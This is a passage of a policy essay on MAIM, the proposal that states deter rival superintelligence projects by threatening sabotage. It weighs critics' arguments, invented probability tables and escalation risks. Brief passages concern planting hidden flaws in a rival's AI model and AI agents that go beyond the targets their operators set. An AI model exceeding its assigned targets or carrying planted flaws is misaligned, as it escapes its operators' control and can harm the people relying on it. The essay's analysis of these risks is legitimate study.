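- Chips and data centres are fairly easy to count, but progress also comes from better algorithms and training methods. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released a model, R1, that it had developed for much less than American companies were spending, and senior officials of both the Biden and Trump administrations said it had surprised them.
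- A breakthrough might happen too quickly for spies to report it and for leaders to act.
- Many companies are working on advanced AI, often at several sites. Arnold counts at least a dozen in the United States alone.
- Spying on a project to monitor it looks much like spying to copy it. The owner will respond with more secrecy, and perhaps with false information about how far it has got.

The United States might see China stockpiling chips for an ordinary national cloud service and mistake this for a bid for superintelligence, or it might miss a real bid. Suppose a rival has 20 large AI projects, one of which is dangerous. If analysts recognise a dangerous project 90 percent of the time and wrongly flag a harmless one 10 percent of the time, they should expect about two false alarms, and a flagged project would have only about a one-in-three chance of being the dangerous one. In the RAND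 Corporation commentary *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*, Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025) also worry about premature attacks based on poor intelligence.

Hendrycks and Khoja accept the danger but say that it comes from the race to superintelligence. They argue that frightened governments with poor information might strike early even without MAIM, and that MAIM at least proposes inspections and regular talks. They add that security at most AI companies is lax enough for a well-resourced state to learn what it needs.

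*Refining MAIM* (2025) argues that the proposal's reasoning about inspections is circular. The essay was published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit concerned with the dangers of advanced AI, but gives only the views of its author, David Abecassis. The original paper says that the threat of sabotage gives a state leverage to demand inspections. But a state can't credibly threaten to punish activity it can't detect, and it needs the inspections to detect that activity. Abecassis thinks a state could avoid this problem by threatening something else that its rival values, though he considers this approach unprecedented and in need of more study.

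The two sides are partly answering different questions. Hendrycks and Khoja are probably right that MAIM did not create the uncertainty and that more inspection would help. This supports their recommendation, but it supports the prediction much less, because a builder that thinks its rival can't see the project has little reason to expect sabotage.

How much visibility a state needs depends on how fast its rival can move. Barnett and Scher (2025), in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, also from MIRI, say that a state must be able to detect and respond to a dangerous project before the other side could secretly complete it. They call the time the other side would need the breakout time. Abecassis reports that some people expect an intelligence recursion to move too fast for any response. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that most projections put the time from recursion to superintelligence at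 months to years, leaving plenty of time to act. Barnett and Scher suggest that governments could also lengthen the breakout time by dismantling data centres or chip factories, much as naval powers agreed to scrap warships in 1922.

### Backups and the length of the delay

Abecassis thinks an attack on a training run would at most erase some progress, because developers can go back to a saved copy of the model. They also watch the model's performance closely and would probably notice the damage well before the run ended.

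The delay therefore depends on how long the attack goes unnoticed. If a saboteur corrupts a run on day 20 and the engineers find out on day 80, they lose 60 days of computing, plus the time needed to find the last good copy. If they notice the next day, they lose almost nothing.

Destroying the hardware would do longer-lasting damage, but Abecassis doubts that malicious code could reach enough of it. The chips may be of different types and belong to different organisations, and operators who notice an attack can switch off the power before it spreads. He has also watched tabletop exercises in which the United States and China commonly sabotaged each other's AI projects in secret. Both sides slowed down, but he had not yet seen spying, cyberattacks or even physical strikes halt AI development in any game. He admits that this is a limited sample.

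Hendrycks and Khoja don't respond directly to the point about backups. Their closest response is that powerful states could block the supply of the best AI hardware for months or years. They also give MAIM the modest goal of delaying dangerous development for some years, until governments can reach an agreement that each can verify.

A delay might be enough for that purpose. If the builder is six months ahead, a six-month delay erases its lead. But the builder can sabotage its rival in return, and then the lead may hardly change. The exercises ended roughly this way, with both sides slowed but still racing.

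Delaney describes an attack that backups would do less to repair, in which a saboteur plants hidden flaws in a model or merely claims to have done so. The owner would still have the model but might not dare to use it for military work, the use its rival most feared. This could be the most useful form of covert sabotage, because the owner would have to search for flaws without knowing whether they existed. But a bluff would become less convincing each time the owner searched and found nothing.

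Barnett and Scher warn that, in the longer term, each side might use up its methods of sabotage while the other improves its defences, until neither can sabotage anything. Borghard and Lonergan made a similar point about cyber operations in general, and thought the resulting pauses helped calm conflicts. Under MAIM, such a pause would be dangerous because it would give the side building the AI time to finish.

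### Moving and hiding the computers

A builder that expected sabotage could spread its computing over many sites or move it underground. Wildeford and Delaney point out that it could also rebuild data centres after an attack or shift a training run to another facility. If developers learn to train large models across scattered computers, no single site will be worth attacking.

Hendrycks and Khoja answer part of this. Today's data centres are too large and give off too much heat to put underground easily. Protecting them would take years of effort and money that the builder would rather spend on research. A builder that hardened its project despite warnings would also reveal its intentions to rivals. Hendrycks and Khoja don't answer the point about distributed training. The original paper suggests that AI tools could help verify compliance if development becomes less centralised, but Arnold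 objects that those tools do not exist yet and may come too late.

The feasibility of sabotage also depends on how much computing a project needs. Barnett and Scher observe that a long training run on many thousands of chips is a fairly easy target. But if a developer can give an existing model dangerous abilities with a small amount of further training, a rival may have no warning and no target worth attacking.

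Barnett and Scher say MAIM also requires AI projects' security to be good enough to keep terrorists and criminals from stealing the models, yet poor enough for rival governments to watch the projects and disrupt them. It's hard to see how a company could aim for that, because most improvements that keep out a criminal gang will also hinder a foreign intelligence service, and the company won't know when it has shut that service out.

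Two of the proposal's original critics at RAND have since proposed nearly the opposite of mutual vulnerability. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) recommends making the American AI industry more resilient to deter conflict. Mazarr's *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* favours restraint and resilience on both sides over threats of preventive war. The disagreement is about how a rival would interpret protection. Hendrycks and Khoja expect a fortified project to cause panic, because its rivals would lose their means of stopping it. The case for resilience is that a state gains little by attacking something that will recover. Resilience would probably calm a rival that feared a temporary setback, but a rival that feared permanent domination would have more reason to attack before the protection was complete.

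### Deciding when a project has gone too far

A nuclear strike is a single event, but AI improves gradually. If the United States moves towards superintelligence in small steps, no particular step gives China an obvious reason to act. Wildeford and Delaney call this the salami-slicing problem.

Hendrycks and his colleagues propose drawing the line at fully automated AI research. Hendrycks has described this as a fleet of thousands of AIs that design the next generation without people, and he distinguishes it from research in which AI only assists. Abecassis thinks this line comes too late to leave any margin for error. An earlier line would also be hard to draw, because a model trained to write better software will usually be better at AI research too. Developers also can't reliably predict what a new model will be able to do, and they can improve it after training. Abecassis would rather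 draw the line at things that are easier to see, such as the manufacture of advanced chips or their concentration in data centres, even though this would delay some of AI's benefits.

Hendrycks and Khoja reply that deterrence doesn't need precise lines. American generals have indicated that the United States might answer a sufficiently destructive cyberattack on critical infrastructure with nuclear weapons, without saying how destructive it would have to be, and nobody has taken down the American power grid. They accept that "AGI" (artificial general intelligence) is too vague to work as a threshold, but argue that governments can start with a rough line and clarify it by talking. If talking fails, the builder learns from the first mild act of sabotage that it has crossed a line. Delaney similarly argues that nobody knows exactly what a Russian aircraft would have to do before a NATO country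 shot it down, but that Russia is probably more careful than it would be if nobody ever responded.

Ambiguous threats can deter, but the power grid is a poor comparison for an AI project. Everyone would notice a national blackout, whereas analysts could disagree for months about whether a company's research was fully automated. The vague threat against attacking the grid also did not stop Volt Typhoon from getting into American utilities. It may have deterred only an attack itself and not the preparation for one, and preparation is the main thing a rival wants to stop in an AI project.

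Sabotage could also work as a signal only if the target understood it, as with the 2019 cyberattack on Iran. An attacker that explained the sabotage to the builder, even in private, would lose some of the deniability that makes the lower steps of the ladder attractive.

### Whether losing the project is enough to deter

RAND's most basic objection would apply even if a rival could see the project, reach it and choose the right moment to sabotage it. Rehman and his co-authors, as quoted by Hendrycks and Khoja, argue that a state that stops its AI programme loses roughly as much as it would lose to sabotage, since it loses the programme either way. It may as well carry on and hope to keep the programme.

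In an invented example, a builder values finishing the project at 100, spends 5 on the attempt, and gains nothing by stopping. If sabotage succeeds with probability *q* and the builder loses only the project, carrying on is worth 100(1 − *q*) − 5, which is worse than stopping only if *q* is above 95 percent. The higher the stakes, the more reliable the sabotage has to be, and MAIM's premise is that the stakes are enormous.

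Punishment is the first of two ways to lower that figure. If the attacker inflicts a further loss of 100 whenever it sabotages the project, continuing the project stops being worthwhile once *q* passes 47.5 percent. MIRI's Abecassis expects MAIM to need something like this, because delay alone seems a weak deterrent against a state that hopes to dominate the world. He considers threats of punishment far more dangerous than threats of denial.

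Hendrycks and Khoja prefer to threaten sabotage only against especially risky methods, such as a recursion, so that the builder can choose safer development instead. If the safer route is worth 40 to the builder, the risky one is better only when *q* is below 55 percent, so sabotage that failed nearly half the time could still change what the builder did. They also say MAIM would be useful against a state determined to race whatever the consequences, because that state would have to spend money on protection and would reveal its intentions.

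This is the best of their replies, because RAND's objection assumes that the only alternative to racing is giving up. But the reply depends on the builder believing that its rival will not attack the safer route. A rival that could not distinguish the safer route from racing might attack both, and the builder would then have little reason to choose the safer one.

### Delaney's 25 percent estimate

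Delaney's review puts a number on the whole argument. He assumes that the United States leads and China does the sabotage, and breaks the prediction into three parts:

| Claim | Delaney's probability |
|---|---|
| China expects an American superintelligence to leave it almost powerless | about 70% |
| If so, China carries out attacks that delay American AI by at least six months | about 60% |
| If both are true, the United States backs down rather than risk a world war | about 60% |

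Multiplying the three probabilities gives 25.2 percent, which he rounds to 25. The figure is his own judgment, not an assessment by IAPS. Raising each probability by ten points would give 39 percent, and lowering each by ten points would give 15 percent.

Delaney describes the result as the chance that this dynamic slows AI development by at least six months. By his own definitions that isn't quite right, because the six-month delay is already part of the second claim. The first two claims together give a 42 percent chance of such a delay, and 25 percent is the chance that the delay happens and the United States then backs down. Delaney also mentions the case in which deterrence works best, where the United States expects sabotage and holds back before China attacks anything, but he leaves it out of the calculation. The estimate is most useful for showing where he thinks the argument could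 fail, and he seems to find all three parts doubtful.

### What states have done so far

Barnett and Scher cite several cases in which states sabotaged a rival's weapons programme, including the Allied attacks on Germany's nuclear work in the Second World War and American cyber operations against North Korea. These cases show that governments are sometimes willing to use sabotage, though Barnett and Scher note that it has typically taken place during wars. There is much less evidence about sabotage of AI projects.

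| Step on the ladder | Public record |
|---|---|
| Espionage | Documented against AI companies |
| Covert sabotage of an AI project | Not observed by April 2025, according to MIRI |
| Open cyberattack to stop an AI project | Not observed by April 2025, according to MIRI |
| Physical attack on data centres | In the Gulf and in the war between Russia and Ukraine, both in 2026 |
| Wider hostilities to stop an AI project | Not observed by April 2025, according to MIRI |

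An example of the first step is the case of a former Google engineer whom American prosecutors charged in 2024 with stealing the company's AI secrets while secretly working with Chinese companies. Such theft can help a rival catch up, but it is weaker evidence that a government is watching for the moment to intervene.

The physical attacks of 2026 took place during wars that had begun over other matters. They show that armed forces will target data centres once they are fighting, but not that a government would start a fight to stop a rival's AI project, which the upper part of the ladder requires.

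The lack of known cases in the middle is harder to interpret. An open attack meant to stop an AI project would be difficult to hide, so the absence of any on record up to April 2025 probably means that nobody had tried one. Covert sabotage could have happened without becoming public. Stuxnet went undetected for years, and a company that found tampering in a training run might keep quiet.

Abecassis asked why, apart from export controls, nobody had seen threats or sabotage aimed at stopping AI progress. Governments may not yet have believed that any project was close to giving its owner a decisive lead, or they may have thought they could catch up by copying, which costs less and is less risky than sabotage. Wildeford and Delaney suggest that governments may still have seen training an AI model as a normal commercial activity and an attack on one as an outrage. Hendrycks and Khoja expect that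 attitude to change as officials come to understand the stakes, and point out that mutual assured destruction would have sounded absurd in 1930.

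## Whether covert sabotage of an AI project puts both sides at risk

Sabotage can coerce a builder only if the builder knows it might happen, but a saboteur needs secrecy to get into a project and stay there. Proponents of MAIM want every state to know that its rivals are ready to disable a dangerous project, yet they also prefer attacks that leave few signs. A builder that sees no signs has no reason to be afraid, but many signs would let it shut the saboteur out and might make it want to retaliate.

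Covert sabotage of an AI project can serve as brinkmanship only if the builder and the saboteur fear the same disaster. Opinions differ on whether sabotage could lead to one.

### Secrecy against coercion

In *The Logic of Coercion in Cyberspace*, Borghard and Lonergan (2017) set out what a coercive threat needs. The state has to communicate the threat clearly, and defiance has to leave the target worse off than compliance would. The target also has to believe that the state can and will act, and that complying will stop the harm.

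Covert sabotage meets most of these requirements poorly, and reassurance may be the hardest to provide. A builder that gave up its riskiest research would want to know that the intruders had left its network, but nobody could prove that they had.

Borghard and Lonergan also examined six strategies of coercion that theorists developed for conventional war. Given the technology of the time, they thought three could work in cyberspace: wearing the enemy down, denying it what it wants, and attacking its leadership. They expected little from intimidation, punishment or "risk", which means raising the danger of worse harm until the target gives in. The risk strategy is close to brinkmanship, whereas sabotage that stops a project is denial. So a saboteur might be able to stop a rival's project but have trouble frightening the rival into giving it up.

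The record up to 2014 fits this fairly well. Jensen, Valeriano and Maness (2017), in *Cyber Compellence*, found that disruption and spying produced no visible near-term change in the target's behaviour. Cyber coercion occasionally won concessions, usually when the United States carried it out and often when it damaged the target's systems. Even then, something other than the cyber operation may have produced the concession, because the United States can put pressure on a target in many other ways. The number of recorded concessions could also be too low, since a government that gave in to a secret threat would have good reason to hide it.

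A state can get around part of the problem by publicising its general ability while hiding the specific means. Tax authorities similarly make it known that they carry out audits but don't say whom they will audit. An article in War on the Rocks proposes making cyber threats with zero-day exploits, which attack flaws still unknown to the software's makers. A state with several of these exploits could in principle reveal one to suggest that it had more.

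A state's reputation for sabotage might discourage a rival from starting an AI project. It is less of a deterrent once the project is under way, because the rival still has to distinguish sabotage from bad luck. The state may also be blamed for failures it didn't cause.

### Stokes's report and a Chinese reply

Jacob Stokes, a former Obama administration official, wrote *Superpowers and AGI* (2026) for the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank. He assumes that AGI exists or soon will, and asks what the United States and China might do at each stage. Wilkins (2026), in *Former Obama Admin Official Says It's Time To Consider Military Strikes*, quotes him as writing that a "laggard state" could try to sabotage the leader's systems by cyberattack or by physically getting inside.

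Stokes thinks cyberattacks for this purpose "might not provoke large-scale retaliation" (TechRadar, *Bomb Chinese data centers to prevent development of AGI*). According to a summary by the Bulgarian news site Dir.bg, he reasons that states already accept cyberattacks to some extent as a normal practice below the threshold of war. He calls missiles and bombs the most dangerous option and says bombing would cross a threshold that neither country has yet crossed with the other.

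CNAS recommends an exercise to work out when and how Washington might try to block a Chinese AGI project, though several headlines made this sound like a call for air strikes. It also recommends preparing to copy or steal the technology if China gets it first, which would narrow a Chinese lead without damaging anything.

Stokes's reason is sound for the cyberattacks states have seen so far. Perry World House's *International Security and Artificial General Intelligence* notes that cyberattacks have never disabled a whole society in the way people once feared, even during the war in Ukraine. But governments learned to tolerate them while the damage was limited, and in Stokes's scenario a country may be about to lose its most important technology. His "might" is therefore important, but TechRadar drops it in its summary, writing that cyberattacks "wouldn't" lead to full-scale retaliation.

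If Stokes is right, cyber sabotage is attractive because it creates little shared danger, which also makes it useless for brinkmanship.

The Chinese state newspaper Global Times replied with a commentary that treated the report as advocating strikes. The commentary compared the use of force against civilian infrastructure to terrorism and pointed out that both countries have nuclear weapons. It also noted how close CNAS is to official Washington and raised the concern that the idea might one day become policy.

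The commentary doesn't mention cyber sabotage. This doesn't show that Beijing considers hacking tolerable, since a writer who wanted to attack the report would naturally choose the bombing. The commentary is better evidence of how threats can arise by accident. Stokes was speculating for a think tank that can't attack anyone, but a state newspaper told its readers that the speculation revealed something about American intentions. Chinese officials who believed the newspaper might be quicker to suspect the United States when one of their projects failed.

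### Whether deterrence is safer than a race

The danger of sabotage also has to be weighed against the danger of forgoing it. In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) argue that racing is against the interests of even the state most likely to win, and they consider MAIM as one alternative. They conclude that both deterrence by sabotage and racing raise the risk of nuclear escalation, but that they can't determine which is worse.

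Their main worry about deterrence is that the milder options, cyberattacks and covert sabotage, may stop working. A government-backed AI project would have much better security than today's companies, and might use large numbers of AI systems to find and fix flaws in its software. If that kept attackers out, the only threat left would be missiles. A state might then fire at a data centre because it wrongly believed that its rival was training its most advanced model there. That mistake could happen if the rival had started hiding its work.

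They add that MAIM depends on both sides believing that pressing ahead will bring sabotage or a military crisis. They also recall a lesson from nuclear history that there is always someone who doesn't get the message.

A race is also dangerous because it leaves less time to negotiate or calm a crisis. AI might make it easier to locate a rival's nuclear weapons, including those on submarines, so each side might fear losing its own and keep them closer to launch. And if both sides think AGI will let the winner dominate, the side that is behind has a motive to start a war before the other finishes.

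Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum illustrate the choice between racing and restraint with a table of payoffs. In the version they attribute to supporters of racing, a state does better by racing whatever its rival does. They then lower the payoff when both states race from 2 to 1, because of the risks, and the payoff for racing alone from 4 to 3, because a lead may not bring dominance. They say racing is then no longer the dominant strategy, but this is true only of strict dominance. If the rival holds back, racing and restraint are now both worth 3, and if the rival races, racing is worth 1 and restraint 0. A state that went by this table alone would therefore still lose nothing by racing.

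Their argument therefore depends on making the rival less likely to race. They think a state's own restraint would help, and they would rather rely on cooperation than threats. But they think deterrence deserves more study, especially if a catastrophe seemed close.

They treat escalation as a drawback of deterrence, whereas in brinkmanship a state uses the risk of escalation to coerce its rival. This could work only if the state could keep the risk at roughly the right level, and they see no reliable way to determine that level.

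### A calculation with invented figures

Four things have to happen before secret sabotage of an AI project leads to disaster for both sides. The project's owner has to discover that the damage was deliberate and identify the attacker. The owner's government then has to treat the sabotage as a grave attack rather than as one more intrusion. Finally, that government's retaliation has to set off an exchange of attacks that gets out of control.

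The figures below are invented, and each one assumes that the steps above it have already happened.

| Step | Calm relations | Severe crisis |
|---|---|---|
| The owner discovers the sabotage | 50% | 50% |
| It identifies the attacker | 60% | 60% |
| Its government treats this as a grave attack | 10% | 50% |
| The reply gets out of control | 10% | 20% |
| All four happen | 0.3% | 3% |

In the worked example that opened the discussion of brinkmanship, a threat coerced only if it carried a risk of about 1 to 5 percent. On these figures, the risk from sabotage falls within that range during a crisis but is far too low to coerce anyone in calm times.

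The tenfold difference comes entirely from how the target's government reacts, which the saboteur can't control and would struggle to estimate. The saboteur can, however, influence how well it hides. If it cut the chance of discovery in the crisis from 50 to 10 percent, the total would drop to 0.6 percent, and the danger would again be too small to coerce.

Giving up secrecy doesn't solve the problem either. If the attacker announced the attack, discovery and identification would be certain. The risk would then be 1 percent in calm times, which is barely enough, and 10 percent in a crisis, which is twice what the saboteur in the example would accept. So in a crisis, secrecy makes the attack safe enough for the attacker to consider.

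The risk accumulates with repeated attacks. Ten operations in calm times, each with a risk of 0.3 percent, would carry a combined risk of about 3 percent if the risks were independent. In a crisis, two operations would bring the total to 5.9 percent, past the saboteur's limit. In practice the risks wouldn't be independent, because a government that had discovered one attack would look harder for the next and be angrier when it found it.

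Other conditions would move the figures too:

- Discovery becomes more likely if engineers routinely check for tampering, and less likely if the damage looks like the faults they deal with every day.
- Identifying the attacker is harder if it worked through an insider, and easier if other victims share what they know.
- A government is more likely to see a grave attack if people died, if its armed forces depended on the target, or if it believes that it has lost a decisive lead.
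- Its reply is more likely to get out of control if nuclear forces are on alert or local commanders have authority to fire, and less likely if the two capitals have a working channel and use it.

### Whose danger it is

Even a 3 percent risk may not coerce the builder, because that risk comes from an attack that has already happened, and stopping the project wouldn't remove it. Only the prospect of further attacks gives the builder a reason to stop, so it has to know that someone is sabotaging the project and will continue to.

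The builder's government also controls much of what happens after an attack. It can identify the attacker and still do nothing, or reply so mildly that there is no risk of war. A government frightened enough to give up its project over a 3 percent risk of disaster could usually avoid most of that risk by not retaliating, which would be a smaller sacrifice.

The saboteur has no such choice and must accept whatever reply its victim chooses, so the same danger puts more pressure on the saboteur than on the builder. A builder could exploit this by letting it be known that its generals might overreact to an attack on its data centres. That would be brinkmanship, but it would protect the AI project. Some teams in Schneider's nuclear wargame did something similar when they planned to give commanders authority to retaliate in case hackers cut off their leaders.

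To work as brinkmanship, sabotage would have to put both sides in danger that the victim's leaders couldn't simply choose to avoid. That danger might come from who else uses the target, what the leaders believe is at stake, a mistake about what caused a failure, or unnoticed damage.

### AI companies that also serve the military

Sabotage of a commercial project might unintentionally disrupt something that the rival's armed forces need. The American Security Project's *Securing the Stack* (2026) says that American government and defence bodies are quickly adopting AI systems that work without human oversight or supply the main basis for federal decisions. It warns that interrupting the data centres that run these systems could endanger vital national functions. TechRadar says that some American military capabilities went offline when Iran hit Amazon data centres with missiles, although it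 gives no details.

The danger resembles the one Schneider saw in command networks that serve both nuclear and conventional forces. An attacker who only wanted to delay a training run could accidentally cause an outage at a military headquarters, and the officers there would have to guess why. During a crisis, they might reasonably take it for the start of an attack. AI agents could make such accidents more likely, because they sometimes go beyond the targets their operators have set.

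The economy could come to depend on the same data centers that AI projects use. Modern War Institute's *Data Center Warfare* considers what would happen if a large share of economic activity relied on a few dozen very large sites. A government would find it much harder to dismiss an attack on one of these as ordinary hacking.

The war in Ukraine offers some evidence to the contrary. American technology companies helped Ukraine's government and army directly, as CSIS's *Data Is Now the Front Line of Warfare* recounts, and Microsoft engineers worked closely with Ukrainians against cyberattacks. On the day of the invasion in 2022, Russian hackers disabled part of a satellite network owned by the American company Viasat and used by the Ukrainian military. The attack also cut off customers in several other European countries. Western governments publicly blamed Russia, but none used force in response.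 Evidently, not every attack on a company that serves an army becomes a reason for war, though in this case the company was serving mainly a foreign army.

The owner can also reduce the danger by keeping systems separate. Companies often train new models on different machines from the ones that run finished models for customers, and armed forces keep their most sensitive work on separate networks. This limits the harm from a broken data centre but not from a flaw in the model itself, because copies of the model can end up on both sets of systems.

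A saboteur that knows its target serves the military may decide not to attack, so this danger is more likely to come from ignorance than from a plan to exploit it. A state that did plan to exploit it would need a target important enough to frighten its rival, but not so important that the attack would start a war. That would be hard to judge, because the company's customer list may well be secret.

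### Stakes that look like national survival

A government may treat sabotage as grave because it believes its survival depends on the project. At the extreme, it may believe that the first state to develop AGI could cancel every other state's nuclear deterrent. An article in Lawfare discusses a claim by Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, that superintelligent AI could find a rival's nuclear weapons with sensors and disable them with billions of tiny drones. In that scenario, the first country to get such a system would soon be the only one with nuclear weapons. The article leaves open whether he is right, since nuclear arsenals might prove hard for AI to defeat.

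Hendrycks and Khoja, who support MAIM, argue that leaders who believe a rival is close to superintelligence will have little trouble justifying an attack on its project as self-preservation, both to their own public and to other countries. But the rival may use the same argument to justify retaliating against whoever took away its best protection.

Higher stakes raise the chance of a dangerous reply, which seems to help brinkmanship, but they also make both sides willing to run more risk. Suppose that in the worked example the value to the builder of finishing the project rises from 10 to 100, and the rival's loss if the builder finishes rises from 50 to 200. Each side still loses 1,000 in a war. The builder will now carry on at any risk below about 9 percent, and the rival will accept up to 20 percent. The 3 percent risk in the crisis column would have been enough to coerce the builder at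 the lower stakes, but it no longer is. The saboteur would have to make the situation three times as dangerous.

The two governments may not agree about the stakes either. CNAS finds that AGI is moving up Beijing's list of priorities but doesn't guide China's AI community as it does Silicon Valley. CNAS also doubts that AGI would automatically bring geopolitical dominance, because a state would still have to turn it into wealth and military power at an acceptable cost. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum think dominance might require a very large lead, which a rival could prevent by stealing the leader's models.

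Such a disagreement could be dangerous because the saboteur might think it was defending its existence, while the victim saw an unprovoked attack on a successful company and didn't understand what it was supposed to stop doing. Wildeford and Delaney fear that the rules of engagement in a contest over superintelligence would be much less clear than they were in the Cuban missile crisis. But this confusion is also a reason to doubt that a threat would work, since the builder has to know what to give up.

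### Ordinary failures blamed on a rival

Large training runs often break down. When Meta trained the biggest of its Llama 3 models on about 16,000 chips, it counted 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days, about one every three hours. It traced most of them to faulty hardware. If engineers on a similar run wrongly suspected foreign tampering in 1 percent of such cases, they would raise about four false alarms in less than two months.

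A state could mistake an accidental failure for sabotage only if a rival had a reputation for sabotage, and MAIM would give every major power that reputation. An innocent rival would also struggle to prove that it had done nothing. In a crisis, leaders might hear of a failed training run on the same day as a warning about enemy submarines, before engineers had finished looking for the cause of the failure.

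The risk that an ordinary fault will be mistaken for sabotage is closer to what Schelling had in mind than deliberate sabotage is, because neither government controls when a chip fails or how an anxious official interprets the failure. The danger lasts as long as the builder keeps training under threat, and most of it goes away if the builder stops. In principle, then, a state could put pressure on its rival by announcing that it was ready to sabotage the project and relying on everyday faults to create the danger.

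The pressure would probably be weak. Engineers expect breakdowns, and most are easy to explain and repair, so very few would reach a minister. The builder could reduce the danger further by investigating properly before accusing anyone. It might also use the threat of sabotage as an excuse, because a company that had wasted a lot of money on a failed run would sometimes rather blame foreign hackers than its own staff.

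A dispute at ByteDance, the Chinese company that owns TikTok, gives some idea of how an investigation might go. In October 2024 the company confirmed that it had dismissed an intern in August for maliciously interfering with the training of an AI model. Online rumours put the damage at more than 8,000 chips and tens of millions of dollars. ByteDance called the figures seriously exaggerated and said the interference had affected a research project but none of its commercial products. In November Chinese media reported that ByteDance was suing the former intern for 8 million yuan, about $1.1 million. According to ByteDance, the intern denied responsibility.

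No government seems to have been involved in the ByteDance sabotage, and the project was small. But ByteDance controlled the machines and employed the suspect, yet people still disagreed about who had done it and how much harm it had caused. Public estimates of the loss were more than ten times what the company sued for, although the claim may not have covered the full loss. Two governments that distrusted each other would have less evidence in common and more reason to believe the larger number.

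The case also suggests that a company would suspect its own staff before looking abroad. This makes a broken chip less likely to lead to war. It also helps a foreign intelligence service that recruits an employee stay hidden, since the company might dismiss the employee and never discover who was behind the sabotage.

### A corrupted model put into use unnoticed

Undetected sabotage may be the most likely to hurt both sides. If a saboteur corrupted a model subtly enough that its owner's tests missed the change, the owner might use the model to manage a power grid or to advise officers on whether an attack was under way. The saboteur couldn't know where the owner would use the model, and a flaw designed to spoil research might have quite different effects elsewhere.

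Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum cite two earlier studies that bear on this danger. In 2018 Edward Geist and Andrew Lohn considered whether an adversary might subvert military decisions by manipulating the AI systems behind them. In 2024 Rivera and colleagues found that language models showed worrying tendencies towards nuclear escalation. Nobody had sabotaged those models, so the finding doesn't show what a corrupted model would do. But it suggests that the owner of a sabotaged model might not recognise bad advice as a sign of tampering, since an ordinary model might give it too.

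A saboteur that corrupted its rival's warning system could become the target of mistaken retaliation. Both sides would then face a danger that neither controlled. But a rival that doesn't know about the flaw can't be afraid of it, so the sabotage would only make an accident more likely.

If the saboteur told the builder in peacetime that the model was corrupt, the builder would presumably stop using it and look for the flaw. That would remove most of the danger and gain the saboteur a delay, which is again denial. Merely claiming to have planted flaws, as Delaney suggests, would work the same way.

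In a war, the builder might keep using the model despite the warning because it had nothing else as good. Both governments would then know that a system neither trusted was helping to decide whether to fire. This would be brinkmanship, but the saboteur would have had to plant the flaw long before the crisis, without knowing how the builder would be using the model by then. The saboteur could still try to end the danger by revealing the flaw, but this would work only if the builder believed there were no others.
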